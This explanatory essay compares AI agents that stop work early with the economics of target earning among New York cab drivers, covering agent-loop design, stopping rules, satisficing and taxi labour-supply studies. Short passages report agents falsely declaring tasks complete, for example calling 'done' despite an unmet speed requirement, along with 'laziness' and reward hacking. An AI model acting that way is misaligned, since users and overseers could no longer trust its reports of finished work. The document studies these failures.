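# Why AI agents stop work early and what they treat as enough

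## How an agent's run ends and what counts as too early

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads what comes back, and then chooses another action or stops. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and researchers test them on jobs that last many hours. The harness is the software around the model. It carries out the actions, enforces any limits, and accepts or refuses the model's decision to stop. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first action to the end.

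Agents often end a run while budget remains and more work would still improve the result. This resembles target earning, a disputed pattern in labour economics in which workers such as cab drivers quit for the day once they reach an income goal. Calling a stop "early" requires a standard, because stopping with time left is sometimes sensible.

### The loop

*How the agent loop works*, developer documentation from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes an agent's run as a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with text, tool requests, or both. The harness runs the requested tools and sends back the results, and the model replies again. The loop ends when the model sends a reply with no tool request, and the user receives the text of that reply as the result.

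The documentation gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it replies with a sentence of plain text announcing the fix. The run ends there because the reply contains no tool request.

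The plain text ended that run, not the passing tests. If the model had sent the same sentence after the second turn, with three tests still failing, the loop would also have ended, unless the developer had added their own check. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's command-line coding agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and explains that the model decides when to stop.

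Most other frameworks share this design. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined seventeen widely used frameworks and found that in thirteen, a signal generated by the model determines whether the loop continues. Depending on the framework, the signal is the absence of a tool request, a set phrase in the text, or a call to a dedicated "done" tool. Three frameworks instead use rules in their own code, such as a defined end event or a cap on the number of rounds. The last framework's documentation did not make clear which method it uses. The researchers chose the seventeen for coverage rather than at random, so the count is only an indication of common practice.

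A harness can also prevent an agent from ending its run. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach a stop hook, code that runs when the agent finishes and can check the result. In the unattended mode of GitHub's agent, if the model stops without declaring the task finished, the harness sends it a message to carry on.

### Five kinds of ending

The test-fixing run finished correctly, but other runs end with a false claim of completion. Wang and Wu's paper contains a clear example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and the agent measured only 27.5. It called the "done" tool anyway, and the harness stopped.

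A log may not distinguish these two endings. Anthropic's toolkit labels a run "success" when the model finishes normally, even if the model wrongly believes it has completed the task. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, Wang and colleagues found that any reply with text and no tool request sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. OpenHands also has a "stuck" status for agents that cannot proceed, but a run that simply stops halfway through is still marked "finished". GitHub separates the end of a run from the completion of the task more clearly. One event means only that the loop has ended, and another, which the model has to trigger, means that the model considers the task fulfilled, though it may be wrong.

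An agent can also give up openly. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which sorts the failures of agents that operate a computer screen, separates runs where the agent declared failure from runs where it wrongly declared success. Giving up is sometimes correct. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, includes a request to convert a file to a format that the available tools can read but cannot write, so further attempts with those tools would waste time.

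Some runs pause so that the agent can ask the user something. *AgentAbstain* treats a question as the right response to "Clean up my Gmail", because cleaning up could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, and a wrong guess could destroy mail. The Strands Agents framework labels runs that halt for human input separately from finished ones. But a needless question also stops the work, and the user comes back to find nothing done.

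Finally, a run can end because it reaches a limit on turns, money or time, or on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An observer can learn little about the agent's judgment from such endings, and their causes vary. Among the failures in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, some agents used up their turns because they could not tell which item they needed on a partly masked screen. Others ran out of steps on tasks that were simply long, such as collecting several invoices from e-mails, downloading the attachments and writing one message about them.

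An agent stops early when it chooses to end its run while the benefits of continuing still outweigh the drawbacks. A cut-off is never an early stop, because the agent didn't choose it. A false claim of completion usually is one, and giving up or stopping to ask a question can be.

### Weighing the next step

One way to define "too early" is by the task's requirements. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before meeting the required end conditions. It also defines the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps acting after producing its final answer. A definition based on requirements is sufficient for tasks such as fixing a failing test or converting a file.

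Many tasks, however, have no such conditions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 research tasks drawn from published science, and in 70 of them the agent got no feedback from the environment on whether it was getting closer to a good answer. A request to make a program faster has a score but no set end point, since almost any program could be a little faster. For tasks like these, whether the agent stopped too early has to be judged by the value of further work.

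Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, set out such a standard for tasks where the agent submits graded attempts and keeps its best score. Let π be the chance that the next step produces a new best, μ the average size of the improvement if it comes, and c the cost of the step, expressed in points. The agent should continue whenever

π × μ > c.

Suppose the next step has a 10% chance of gaining 15 points, so it gains 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points on average. If taking the step deducts 1 point, the agent should take it, because stopping there gives up an expected gain of half a point. If the step deducts 2 points, the agent should not take it.

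That last case needs more care because a step that isn't worthwhile on its own could still lead to later gains. To address this, Zheng and colleagues make two assumptions. First, the chance of a new best score never rises with the length of the run or the time since the last improvement. Second, the expected size of an improvement depends on headroom, the distance between the run's best score and a reference level for the task, and never shrinks as headroom grows. They then prove that continuing is strictly better than stopping if π × μ exceeds c now. They also prove that if π × μ would be no more than c even at the higher chance that follows a fresh improvement, stopping is best, however recently the run improved.

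The model doesn't settle whether to stop in cases that fall between those conditions. For example, suppose each step deducts 1 point and an improvement adds 15 on average. Right after an improvement, the chance of another is 10%, so the step's expected gain is 1.5 points before the deduction. After a long run without improvement, the chance has dropped to 5% and the expected gain to 0.75, so the step on its own loses 0.25 points on average. Continuing might still be worthwhile, because a new best would raise the chance of further improvements.

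Zheng and colleagues checked how often the dry spell affects the decision, using recorded runs from two benchmarks, AutoLab (36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours) and FrontierSWE (34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour cap). When they looked one step ahead, setting the dry spell to zero left the decision unchanged in 80% of working steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE, so headroom and elapsed time were enough to decide in most cases.

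The first assumption does not hold for every task. An agent that spends an hour building a test rig scores nothing in that hour but has a better chance of scoring in the next. The rule also covers pass-or-fail tasks, where the gain is the whole value of success. In those tasks, the agent is right to give up when the chance of success is too small to justify another attempt.

### Satisficing

The rule requires π, μ and c, which an agent seldom knows. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), made the same objection to theories of human choice and proposed a rule that needs far less information. In his example, a person selling a house considers any offer of at least $15,000 satisfactory and takes the first such offer.

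A seller content with $16,000 would still prefer $25,000, but Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Accepting a good enough option can also save a great deal of calculation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he examined fewer than 100 lines in each of two such positions.

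Simon called this way of choosing satisficing, and the cut-off an aspiration level. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) contrasted it with the economist George Stigler's analysis of buying a used car. Stigler's buyer follows the gain-against-cost rule, searching until the cost of more search equals its marginal return, while Simon's buyer stops at the first car that is good enough. Aspiration levels rise with experience where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. A searcher who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the search without lowering the standard, a response Simon associated with more persistent organisms.

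Satisficing can also be optimal, so it isn't necessarily an error. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon showed that the best acceptance price for the house on any given day equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on. A seller who uses that price is both satisficing and optimising, though computing it takes nearly complete knowledge of future offers. In the model from Zheng and colleagues, if dry spells don't affect the chance of a new best, the optimal policy is to stop as soon as headroom falls to a certain threshold, which means the score has reached a certain level. That level stays the same or falls over time, much like a falling aspiration.

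An agent that stops at "good enough" is not necessarily making a mistake. It will stop at the right time if its threshold for "good enough" reflects what is left to gain and what the time is worth, but only by luck if the threshold comes from habit or from the first test that happened to pass.

### "Laziness"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, uses the term agentic "laziness" for models that stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much of its context window it had used, and reported that this helped to limit laziness, along with other measures. The passage describing this training gives no figure for the size of the effect.

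"Laziness" is a broader term than early stopping, because an agent can cut corners and still use all the time it is given. The word also suggests that the agent dislikes effort, which the definition does not require, since an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will also stop early. The term has already been applied to reward hacking, a different failure that keeping the agent at work for longer would not necessarily fix. In July 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that reward hacking was "a sort of 'laziness'", meaning that models take the easiest path to a goal despite the rules they have.

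### When a short run is the right one

However, the user may want a short run. According to Anthropic's documentation, a question about which files are in a folder should take a turn or two. The documentation recommends a low effort setting for simple jobs. It also recommends a spending limit as a good default for agents in production, because a loop without limits can run long on a request such as "improve this codebase". Liu (2026) notes in *When May an Agent Stop?* that an agent that never stops wastes calls and can compound risk.

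The gain-against-cost rule accounts for much of this objection through c. Each extra minute matters more to a user waiting at the keyboard than to one who has left the agent running overnight, so the same stop can be right for the first and early for the second. We can't infer c from a declared budget, the time or money a run may use, because someone who allows twelve hours has set a limit and has not necessarily asked for twelve hours of work. The objection is weakest on benchmarks that score only the best result at the deadline, where using more time doesn't lower the agent's score.

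Unused budget alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent stopped too early. In the AutoLab runs, the two models that stopped earliest ranked last in points gained per unit of declared budget, but first and second in points gained per unit of time worked. Neither ranking settles whether they stopped too soon, because the first counts hours they never used and the second favors any run that makes the easy gains and then stops.

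Stopping at the same point in the budget can forfeit very different gains, even when runs have stalled for about as long. In two runs by one model on one AutoLab task, both had gone about a tenth of the budget without improving when they reached the 35% mark. The run at 65 points gained another 22.7 before it ended, while the run at 91 gained 1.0.

Better evidence comes from comparing a run that stopped with similar runs that did not. For each early ending, Zheng and colleagues found other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and had scores within 5 points at that moment. By the deadline, those runs had gained a further 4.8 points on average on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Matching the AutoLab runs more closely, including on recent progress, gave gains of between 4.7 and 8.4 points. The agents that carried on may have had a promising idea that the others lacked,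 which would inflate these gains somewhat. The figures also leave out the cost of the extra hours. They show that there was usually room to improve, but whether the improvement was worth those hours depends on who was paying for them.

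## How an income target makes a worker stop

A target earner, like Simon's house seller, stops after reaching a threshold. The economic theory of target earning also explains why the threshold matters. The worker cares more about a dollar below the target than about a dollar above it. In the gain-against-cost rule, the gain from another hour therefore drops suddenly when the day's income reaches the target, while the cost stays the same.

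### The standard model

The income-target theory departs from a simpler model in which workers who choose their own hours, as many cab drivers do, keep working as long as an hour's pay is worth more to them than the effort of earning it. *Loss Aversion and Labor Supply* (Goette, Huffman and Fehr, 2004) explains why the day's earnings so far should barely affect that comparison. People who plan ahead spread extra income over the rest of their lives. A good morning barely changes a driver's lifetime wealth, so the next dollar is worth almost as much to the driver as the last.

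Suppose a driver gains 2 units of utility (economists' measure of how much a person values an outcome) from each dollar earned, and loses 3h² units to fatigue over h hours of driving. Each hour is more tiring than the one before, and after h hours the driver is losing 6h units per hour. At a wage of w dollars an hour, the driver stops when 2w = 6h, which is after w/3 hours. That is 5.3 hours at $16, 6.7 at $20 and 8.3 at $25.

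Under this model, a driver works longer when pay rises temporarily, and a windfall, such as a large tip in the morning, does not change the driver's hours. A permanent rise also makes the driver richer for life, which reduces the need to work. Tests of the model therefore depend on pay that varies from day to day.

### Adding a target

A reference point is the level against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. Loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made central to their theory of choice, means giving more weight to falling short of that level than to exceeding it by the same amount. Suppose a driver has an income target T and the utility of a day is

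I + m(I − T) − 3h²,

where I is the day's income and m measures the gain or loss against the target. Gains count once and losses twice, so finishing $10 over the target adds 10 units through m, and finishing $10 under it subtracts 20.

Below the target, another dollar adds 1 unit as income and removes 2 units of loss, for a total of 3. Above the target, it adds 1 unit as income and 1 as gain, for a total of 2. At an hourly wage of w, the value of an hour's work therefore falls from 3w to 2w at the target. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) analyse the general form of this model, which has the same abrupt drop, in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*.

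Suppose the target T is $160 and the wage is $20 an hour. The driver reaches the target after 8 hours, when another hour of work adds 48 units of fatigue. The pay for an extra hour is worth 60 units just before the target and 40 just after it. Since 40 is less than 48, the driver goes home.

We can find the hours at other wages from two simpler cases. A driver who valued every dollar at 3 units would work w/2 hours, and one who valued every dollar at 2 units would work w/3 hours. The target earner behaves like the 3-unit driver until income reaches $160 and like the 2-unit driver after that.

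| Hourly wage | Hours if a dollar is always worth 3 | Hours if a dollar is always worth 2 | Hours with a $160 target | Day's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | $128 |
| $18 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.9 | $160 |
| $20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 | $160 |
| $25 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 | $208 |

At $16 an hour, the driver gets too tired to go on before reaching the target. At $18 and $20, the driver stops exactly at the target. At $25, the driver reaches it after 6.4 hours and keeps driving, because the pay from another hour is worth 50 units even at the lower value, while the added fatigue is equivalent to a loss of only 38.

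Hours fall as the wage rises only in a middle band of this range. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) gives formulas for the two ends of the band, which in this example are about $17.89 and $21.91. Within the band the driver always earns $160, so a 1% higher wage means about 1% less work. As the wage rises, hours climb to 8.9 at the lower end, fall to 7.3 at the upper end and then climb again. Stronger loss aversion widens the band. If losses counted only 1.1 times as much as gains, it would run from $21.38 to $21.91, and few days would fall inside it.

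People with the same target can also respond to pay in opposite ways. A second driver might tire faster, with an effort cost of 4h² for h hours of work. At $20 an hour, this driver stops after 7.5 hours with $150, short of the target. If the wage drops to $18, the first driver works longer to reach $160, while the second stops sooner, after 6.75 hours. Averaging their hours could completely hide the target's effect. O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that a target should also make incomes bunch at the reference point.

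An income target can lengthen a driver's day as well as shorten it. At $18 an hour, the driver with a target works 8.9 hours, while someone who always values a dollar at 2 units works 6. Whether the target shortens the day depends on the driver used for comparison. Farber's standard driver values a dollar midway between the two levels, which would be 2.5 units here. That driver would work 7.5 hours at $18 and 8.3 at $20, so the target adds almost an hour and a half at $18 and takes off 20 minutes at $20.

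A windfall also affects when the driver stops. If a passenger leaves an extra $20 in the morning on a day that pays $20 an hour, the driver reaches $160 and stops after 7 hours instead of 8. Goette and colleagues add that people often care more about each dollar as they get closer to a goal. A windfall might then make the driver work harder for a while before quitting early, because it brings the target closer.

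Farber points out that stopping at a target is an inefficient way to earn money. Our driver works 8.9 hours on an $18 day and 8 hours on a $20 day. Swapping those hours would bring in $1.78 more for the same total time. The loss is small because the two wages are close, and it grows as they move apart. Within a single day, though, the driver is consistent, because in this model falling short of $160 matters to them. The inefficiency comes from judging each day separately, which economists call narrow bracketing. A driver with a weekly target could make up on Thursday for earning too little on Monday.

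### Where the target comes from

So far T has been $160. It could be a fixed habit, such as a round number the driver settled on years ago. Goette and colleagues cite experiments in which even arbitrarily assigned goals worked as reference points. In one, people seemed about twice as willing to put in extra effort to reach a goal as to go beyond it. But with a fixed target, if fares rose for good and everyone knew it, a driver in the middle range would work less every day from then on.

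The target could also come from the past, for instance from average income on recent days. It would then adjust to a fare rise as the better days entered the average. But a plain average would still be too low for a predictably busy Saturday, so a driver using it would tend to go home early on the days they knew would be good.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) propose in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* that a person's reference point is what they recently expected. In their example, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 makes them richer than before. When people are unsure what will happen, they compare the actual outcome with each outcome they thought possible, and weight each comparison by that outcome's probability. Someone who gets $50 after expecting either $0 or $100 with equal probability feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss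 relative to $100. If losses count twice as much as gains, the loss outweighs the gain.

Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that these expectations are rational, so drivers correctly predict both the pay available and their own response to it. A driver who would go home at $160 can't expect to earn $250. Drivers can only plan to do what they would still want to do once they expected it, a condition Kőszegi and Rabin call a personal equilibrium. If several plans qualify, the driver picks the best one. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, under these assumptions, loss aversion has no effect on people's choices when nothing is uncertain, because someone who knows exactly what will happen has no surprises to count as gains or losses.

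The effect of a pay rise therefore depends on whether the worker expected it. The driver with the $160 target might have set it by expecting to work 8 hours at $20 an hour. If the wage unexpectedly turns out to be $21, the driver reaches $160 after about 7.6 hours and stops. A driver who knew about the $21 in advance and planned the same 8 hours would have a target of $168 and would work all 8. A driver who expected $21 but got only $20 would work 8.4 hours to reach the same $168.

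Kőszegi and Rabin's own model of a driver allows for gains and losses in effort as well as income. The driver works the morning, learns what the afternoon will pay, and decides whether to stay. Suppose that an afternoon's effort is worth $100 to the driver, that losses again count twice as much as gains, and that the driver beforehand gave equal chances to an afternoon good enough to work for certain and one poor enough to skip. The actual offer lies somewhere in between. Putting these numbers into their condition for continuing gives the lowest offer the driver will accept:

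- If the morning paid what the driver expected, the driver stays for anything above $100. This holds whether the expected morning income was $90 or $130.
- If the morning fell $20 short, the driver stays for anything above $96, to make up some of the loss.
- If the morning went as expected but the driver had put the chance of a good afternoon at three in four, the driver stays for anything above about $82. Having expected to work and to earn well, they would feel going home as a loss of income, and the work itself would be less of an unwelcome surprise.

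An expected rise in pay therefore either has no effect on whether the driver stays or makes staying more likely, depending on when in the day it comes. It also makes the driver more likely to turn up. Early stopping comes from surprises, because an unexpectedly good morning raises the pay the driver needs in order to stay. Even then, the effect on hours is uncertain if a good morning usually means a good afternoon, since the better afternoon is a reason to keep driving.

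Farber adds expected income to the simpler model of the middle range and shows that the range moves with the expected wage. With the preferences in our example, it runs from about 9% below the expected wage to 12% above it. Drivers should act like target earners when the day's pay differs slightly from what they expected, and like standard workers when it differs a lot. Target earning can therefore explain less about hours in general, since many differences in pay are either predictable or large.

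Expectations also change during the day. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, model a target that gradually adjusts to unexpected earnings. If the target adjusts immediately, the driver behaves as in the standard model, and if it never adjusts, it stays fixed all day. In the earlier example, the target was fixed and a $20 windfall shortened the day from 8 hours to 7. If the target has risen by $10 by the afternoon, the driver stops after 7.5 hours, and if it has risen by the full $20, the windfall makes no difference. Recent earnings should therefore affect quitting more than earnings from early in the shift.

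Some evidence is hard to interpret because a worker's target can adjust quickly. *Toward an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labor Supply* reports a field experiment with vendors in open-air markets. Expected pay rises led the vendors to work longer hours, as both the standard model and the expectations model predict, but their response to an early windfall went against the behavioural models. Thakral and Tô note that a windfall with no effect on total work doesn't rule out expectations as the reference point, because the target may have moved by the time the worker decides to stop.

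### A target for hours as well

A driver who expects to earn $160 in 8 hours may also mind working a ninth hour. *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (Crawford and Meng, 2011) follows Kőszegi and Rabin in giving drivers both an income target and an hours target. Working past the hours target counts as a loss, as does earning less than the income target.

The driver starts the day below both the income target and the hours target. Income below its target counts as a loss, while hours below theirs do not, so the driver is more willing to work than in the standard model. Once the driver reaches one target, the two effects cancel out and the driver weighs income against effort as in the standard model. Once the driver has passed both, extra hours count as losses and extra income only as gains, so the driver is less willing to work than in the standard model.

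Which target a driver reaches first depends on how much they make per hour that day. With targets of $160 and 8 hours, a driver making $25 an hour reaches the income target first, after 6.4 hours. At $16 an hour, the driver reaches the hours target first, with only $128, and needs 10 hours to make $160. In the simplest version of the model, with constant values for income and effort, the driver stops at either the first or the second target reached, depending on how much they value income relative to effort. Drivers who stop at the first would work 6.4 hours at $25 an hour and 8 hours at $16, while those who stop at the second would work 8 and 10 hours.

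Both kinds of driver work less on the better-paid day, but they don't always stop because of income. A driver who stops at the second target stops on good days because of the hours target and on bad days because of the income target. Someone who looked only at the good days could conclude that the driver had no income target.

### Why a free choice of target explains nothing

The theory predicts almost nothing if an economist can choose the target after seeing when the driver stopped. Suppose a driver works 7 hours on Monday, 8.5 on Tuesday and 9.5 on Wednesday, always at $20 an hour. The standard model can explain this only if the days differ in some other way, but a target model can explain it by assuming targets of $140, $170 and $190. With the preferences in our example, a driver earning $20 an hour will stop exactly at any target from about $133 to $200. Stronger loss aversion would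 widen that range to cover almost any day's earnings.

Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, prove that, for any record of what a person chose at given prices, there are reference points and well-behaved preferences that make every choice the best one available. Their proof sets each reference point equal to what the person chose and weights losses heavily enough that any move away from that choice is unattractive.

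Testing the theory requires more than knowing the driver's targets. Blow and Crawford also show that if the driver's trade-off between income and hours can change freely whenever the target changes, only days with exactly the same target can contradict the theory. To get useful predictions, they assume that the trade-off changes only when income or hours cross between loss and gain.

Researchers need a rule for setting a worker's income target that doesn't depend on when the worker stopped, since that is what they want to explain. Crawford and Meng set a driver's income and hours targets at the driver's averages on earlier shifts on the same day of the week. Blow and Crawford cite a 2025 study that asked drivers directly for their expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory narrows the choice a good deal by basing the target on recent expectations, but researchers still have to decide which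 expectations count as recent. Laboratory experiments on whether expectations act as reference points have given mixed results, according to Thakral and Tô.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger call the choice of reference point a "powerful degree of freedom", and warn that a test of loss aversion also tests the assumption that people judge each day separately. If the test fails, either loss aversion or that assumption could be wrong. An AI agent's supposed target also needs independent evidence, since researchers could label any score at which it stops a target afterwards.

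## What cab drivers and other workers do

Cab drivers became the main test case for target earning because many of them can go home whenever they like. In New York, a driver who doesn't own a cab usually leases one for a 12-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps all the fares and tips. During the shift, the driver alone gets the pay for an extra hour and bears the effort. Economists have studied these drivers since the 1990s, and their conclusions have changed with sample size and how they count working time.

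### Shorter hours on better days

*Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) used three samples of drivers' records. Farber reports that the samples covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers in spring 1994, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers in autumn 1990, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers in November 1988. Hourly earnings on one day did not predict earnings on the next, so a good day was a temporary rise in pay. Under the standard model, drivers should work longer on such a day.

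Economists measure how working hours respond to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in hours for a 1% rise in hourly pay. A driver who always stops at the same income has an elasticity of −1. Under the standard model, the elasticity is positive. When Camerer and colleagues simply compared hours with hourly earnings, they found elasticities between −0.19 and −0.62.

Division bias can make a simple comparison of hours and wages show a negative elasticity even if drivers ignore their pay. The paper trip sheets that drivers filled in for each shift don't show an hourly wage, so researchers compute it by dividing the day's income by the hours worked. A mistake in the hours therefore changes the computed wage in the opposite direction. If a driver earns $160 in 8 hours, the true wage is $20 an hour. If the sheet shows 10 hours by mistake, the computed wage is $16, and if it shows 6.4 hours,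 the wage is $25. If three drivers all had this same day, but one sheet was correct and the other two contained these errors, the recording errors alone would produce an elasticity of exactly −1.

To get around this, Camerer and colleagues predicted each driver's wage from what other drivers earned on the same day, since an error in one driver's sheet doesn't affect the others. If division bias had been the main cause of the negative estimates, this should have moved them towards zero. In the two larger samples they fell instead, to between −0.93 and −1.31. In the 70-shift sample the estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for inexperienced drivers averaged about −1.

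Using other drivers' wages solves only part of the problem because, as Thakral and Tô point out, some features of a day affect all drivers' wages and hours at once. If many drivers go home early before a holiday, for example, those who stay out may find passengers faster, and high hourly earnings will coincide with short shifts across the city. A daily elasticity also makes sense only if pay is fairly steady within each day, and Farber disputed that it is.

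### The chance of stopping after each trip

Farber, in *Is tomorrow another day?* (2005), dropped the daily wage and looked at each moment when a driver had finished a trip and could either continue or go home. In its simplest form, his model is

chance of stopping = α × hours so far + β × income so far + other factors,

where the other factors include the time, the weather, the cab's location and who is driving. Both theories predict that α is positive, because drivers get tired. They differ on β. After 8 hours of work, a driver with an income target should be more likely to stop with $180 in hand than with $150, while under the standard model the extra $30 should hardly matter. The same method works for an AI agent, with its score in place of income.

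According to Crawford and Meng, income had a significant effect on stopping in Farber's data until Farber added driver fixed effects and other controls. A fixed effect gives each driver a baseline tendency to stop, so the model mostly compares a driver's good days with the same driver's bad days. Without fixed effects, differences between drivers can look like evidence of an income target. Suppose one driver earns $22 an hour and always works 8 hours, and another earns $18 an hour and always works 10. After 8 hours, the first has $176 and stops, while the second has $144 and keeps driving. Income seems to explain who stops, although neither driver uses it to decide.

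Farber concluded that stopping depends mainly on hours and that the day's income has only a small effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Farber estimated that an extra $100 raised the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Thakral and Tô calculated that the data fit anything from a 2% fall to a 4.4% rise in the chance of stopping when income is 10% higher.

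In a later paper, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber added an income target to the model and estimated it from the data. The chance of stopping rose sharply when a driver's income reached the estimated target. But most shifts ended before the driver reached it, and the target varied so widely and unpredictably from day to day that it was little help in forecasting when a driver would stop. Farber concluded that targets were not important.

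Crawford and Meng answered that the instability came partly from Farber's model, which gave each driver the same average target every day of the week, although incomes in the sample were clearly higher from Thursday to Sunday. They reanalyzed the same data using their own targets for drivers' income and hours, and divided the shifts by whether the driver had earned more or less than expected early in the day.

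When early earnings were high, hours strongly affected whether drivers stopped and income did not. When early earnings were low, the reverse was true. Drivers who stop at whichever target they reach second would behave this way. Under the standard model, the effects of hours and income should be the same in both cases, provided that early earnings do little to predict later ones. The result also accounts for both earlier findings. Hours can predict stopping across all shifts while the elasticity is still negative, because on some days drivers stop when they reach their income target.

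Crawford and Meng report in a footnote that a 2008 version of their paper found the opposite pattern, in which the first target mattered more. They attribute the change to a flaw in how that version divided the shifts, and the correction looks sound. Still, either pattern would have counted as support for targets, which is a reason for caution. The pattern also depends on drivers being alike. Farber cites a study by Kirk Doran of 66 New York drivers, about half of whom were more likely to stop after an unexpected gain in income.

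### Every trip in the city

New York later required every cab to record its trips electronically, so researchers no longer had to rely on handwritten records and small samples. Farber obtained the records of all trips from 2009 to 2013, about 180 million a year, and analysed a random sample of 8,802 drivers who had worked just over 5 million shifts.

He first asked how much of the variation in pay could surprise a driver, since in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory only surprises count as gains or losses. The hour, day of the week, season and holidays accounted for 77% of the variation in average hourly earnings, and lasting changes, mainly a fare rise in September 2012, for another 11%. The remaining 12% was unanticipated, so even a strong aversion to falling short could explain only a small part of the variation in drivers' hours.

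Farber also estimated the elasticity with controls for the predictable part of pay. A simple comparison gave −0.10. Using the earnings of a separate group of drivers to remove division bias raised it to 0.59, meaning drivers worked about 6% longer on days when pay was unexpectedly 10% higher. The elasticity was 0.37 on day shifts and 0.63 on night shifts. Night drivers have more freedom to react, because day drivers often have to hand the cab over in the afternoon. If drivers were target earners, that freedom should have made the elasticity more negative at night than during the day, but it was higher.

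The data were also suitable for detecting target earning, because a target earner cuts hours only when pay is fairly close to what the driver expected. Farber calculated that if losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, this range runs from about 14% below expected pay to 13% above it. Average pay fell within that range on 98% of the days. The elasticity was 0.38 on the half of days when pay was closest to expectations and 0.58 on the rest. That difference is weak evidence of targets, but both figures are well above zero.

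Averages could hide a minority of target earners, so Farber also estimated an elasticity for each driver with at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. About 25% of day drivers and 11% of night drivers had negative elasticities, some of them probably by chance. Only about one driver in a thousand had an elasticity below −0.5. Thakral and Tô, who cite the version published in 2015, report that a larger share had negative elasticities, a third of day drivers and a seventh of night drivers.

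Experience seems to raise drivers' elasticity, as it did in the 1997 study by Camerer's team. In Farber's study, new drivers' elasticity rose from about 0.3 in the second week to 0.7 by the third year. Part of this could be selection, because drivers who left within 12 shifts had responded less to pay than those who stayed. But the rise also appears among drivers who stayed longer, which suggests that they learned to take advantage of good days. The two studies differ on where drivers start. New drivers' elasticity was about −1 in the 1997 study and above zero in Farber's, even in the first week.

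Farber also found that 7% fewer cabs were on the road in hours with rain. Hourly earnings were no higher than usual in those hours, which contradicts the popular explanation that rain brings more passengers and so lets drivers reach their targets and quit sooner. Cabs had passengers for 4.8% more of the time, but covered 2.4% fewer miles with them because traffic was slower. Farber's explanation is that driving in rain is unpleasant and pays nothing extra.

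These results rule out a fixed daily target as a general account of how drivers respond to a busy day. They are weaker evidence about how drivers respond to their own luck, because both the one-eighth share and the elasticity of 0.59 rest on average earnings across many drivers, and averaging removes events such as two airport trips in a row. When the whole city is busy, more good fares usually follow, which is a reason to stay out. A lucky fare may not make later good fares more likely, so a driver could work longer on busy days and still quit sooner after a lucky fare.

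### The last hour's earnings

Thakral and Tô studied individual earnings with the records for 2013, which covered 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers. Like Farber, they asked whether a driver stops after each trip, but they changed how the model handles hours. Income and hours rise together during a shift, so a small error in the modeled effect of hours can appear as an effect of income. When Thakral and Tô simulated drivers who ignored income and quit after a set number of hours, the older models sometimes still showed income effects, both positive and negative.

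Their own method compares only trips that end at about the same point in the shift. Among the 2.3 million trips that ended around 8.5 hours in, a driver who had earned 10% more, or about $26, was 3% more likely to stop, after controlling for the driver, time, neighbourhood and weather. That raises the chance of stopping only from 13.2% to about 13.6%. Another ten minutes of work raises it by more than twice as much.

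In Thakral and Tô's study, adding driver fixed effects moved the income effect from close to zero to clearly positive, the opposite direction from Farber's 2005 study. They argue that drivers with higher average earnings also tend to work longer, which hides the effect in comparisons between drivers.

More surprisingly, the effect depended on when the money came in. If the extra 10% came in the eighth hour, the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours rose by 10%. If it came in the fifth, the chance rose by less than 4%, and extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect. A driver with a fixed daily target would respond equally to extra money from any hour, and a driver who fit the standard economic model would not respond to it at all.

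Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with their adaptive reference point, the gradually adjusting target described earlier. They estimate that the target adjusts to about 40% of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90% within four. If a driver makes an unexpected $20, the target is $8 higher an hour later and $18 higher after four hours. The driver is then only $2 ahead of the target, so the surprise has almost no effect on when they stop. This could explain why studies of whole days find so little sign of targets.

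### Breaks and long trips

In the main recent challenge, *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) argue that drivers without any target would show both the negative elasticities and the effect of recent earnings. They used the same electronic records, mostly from the summer of 2012.

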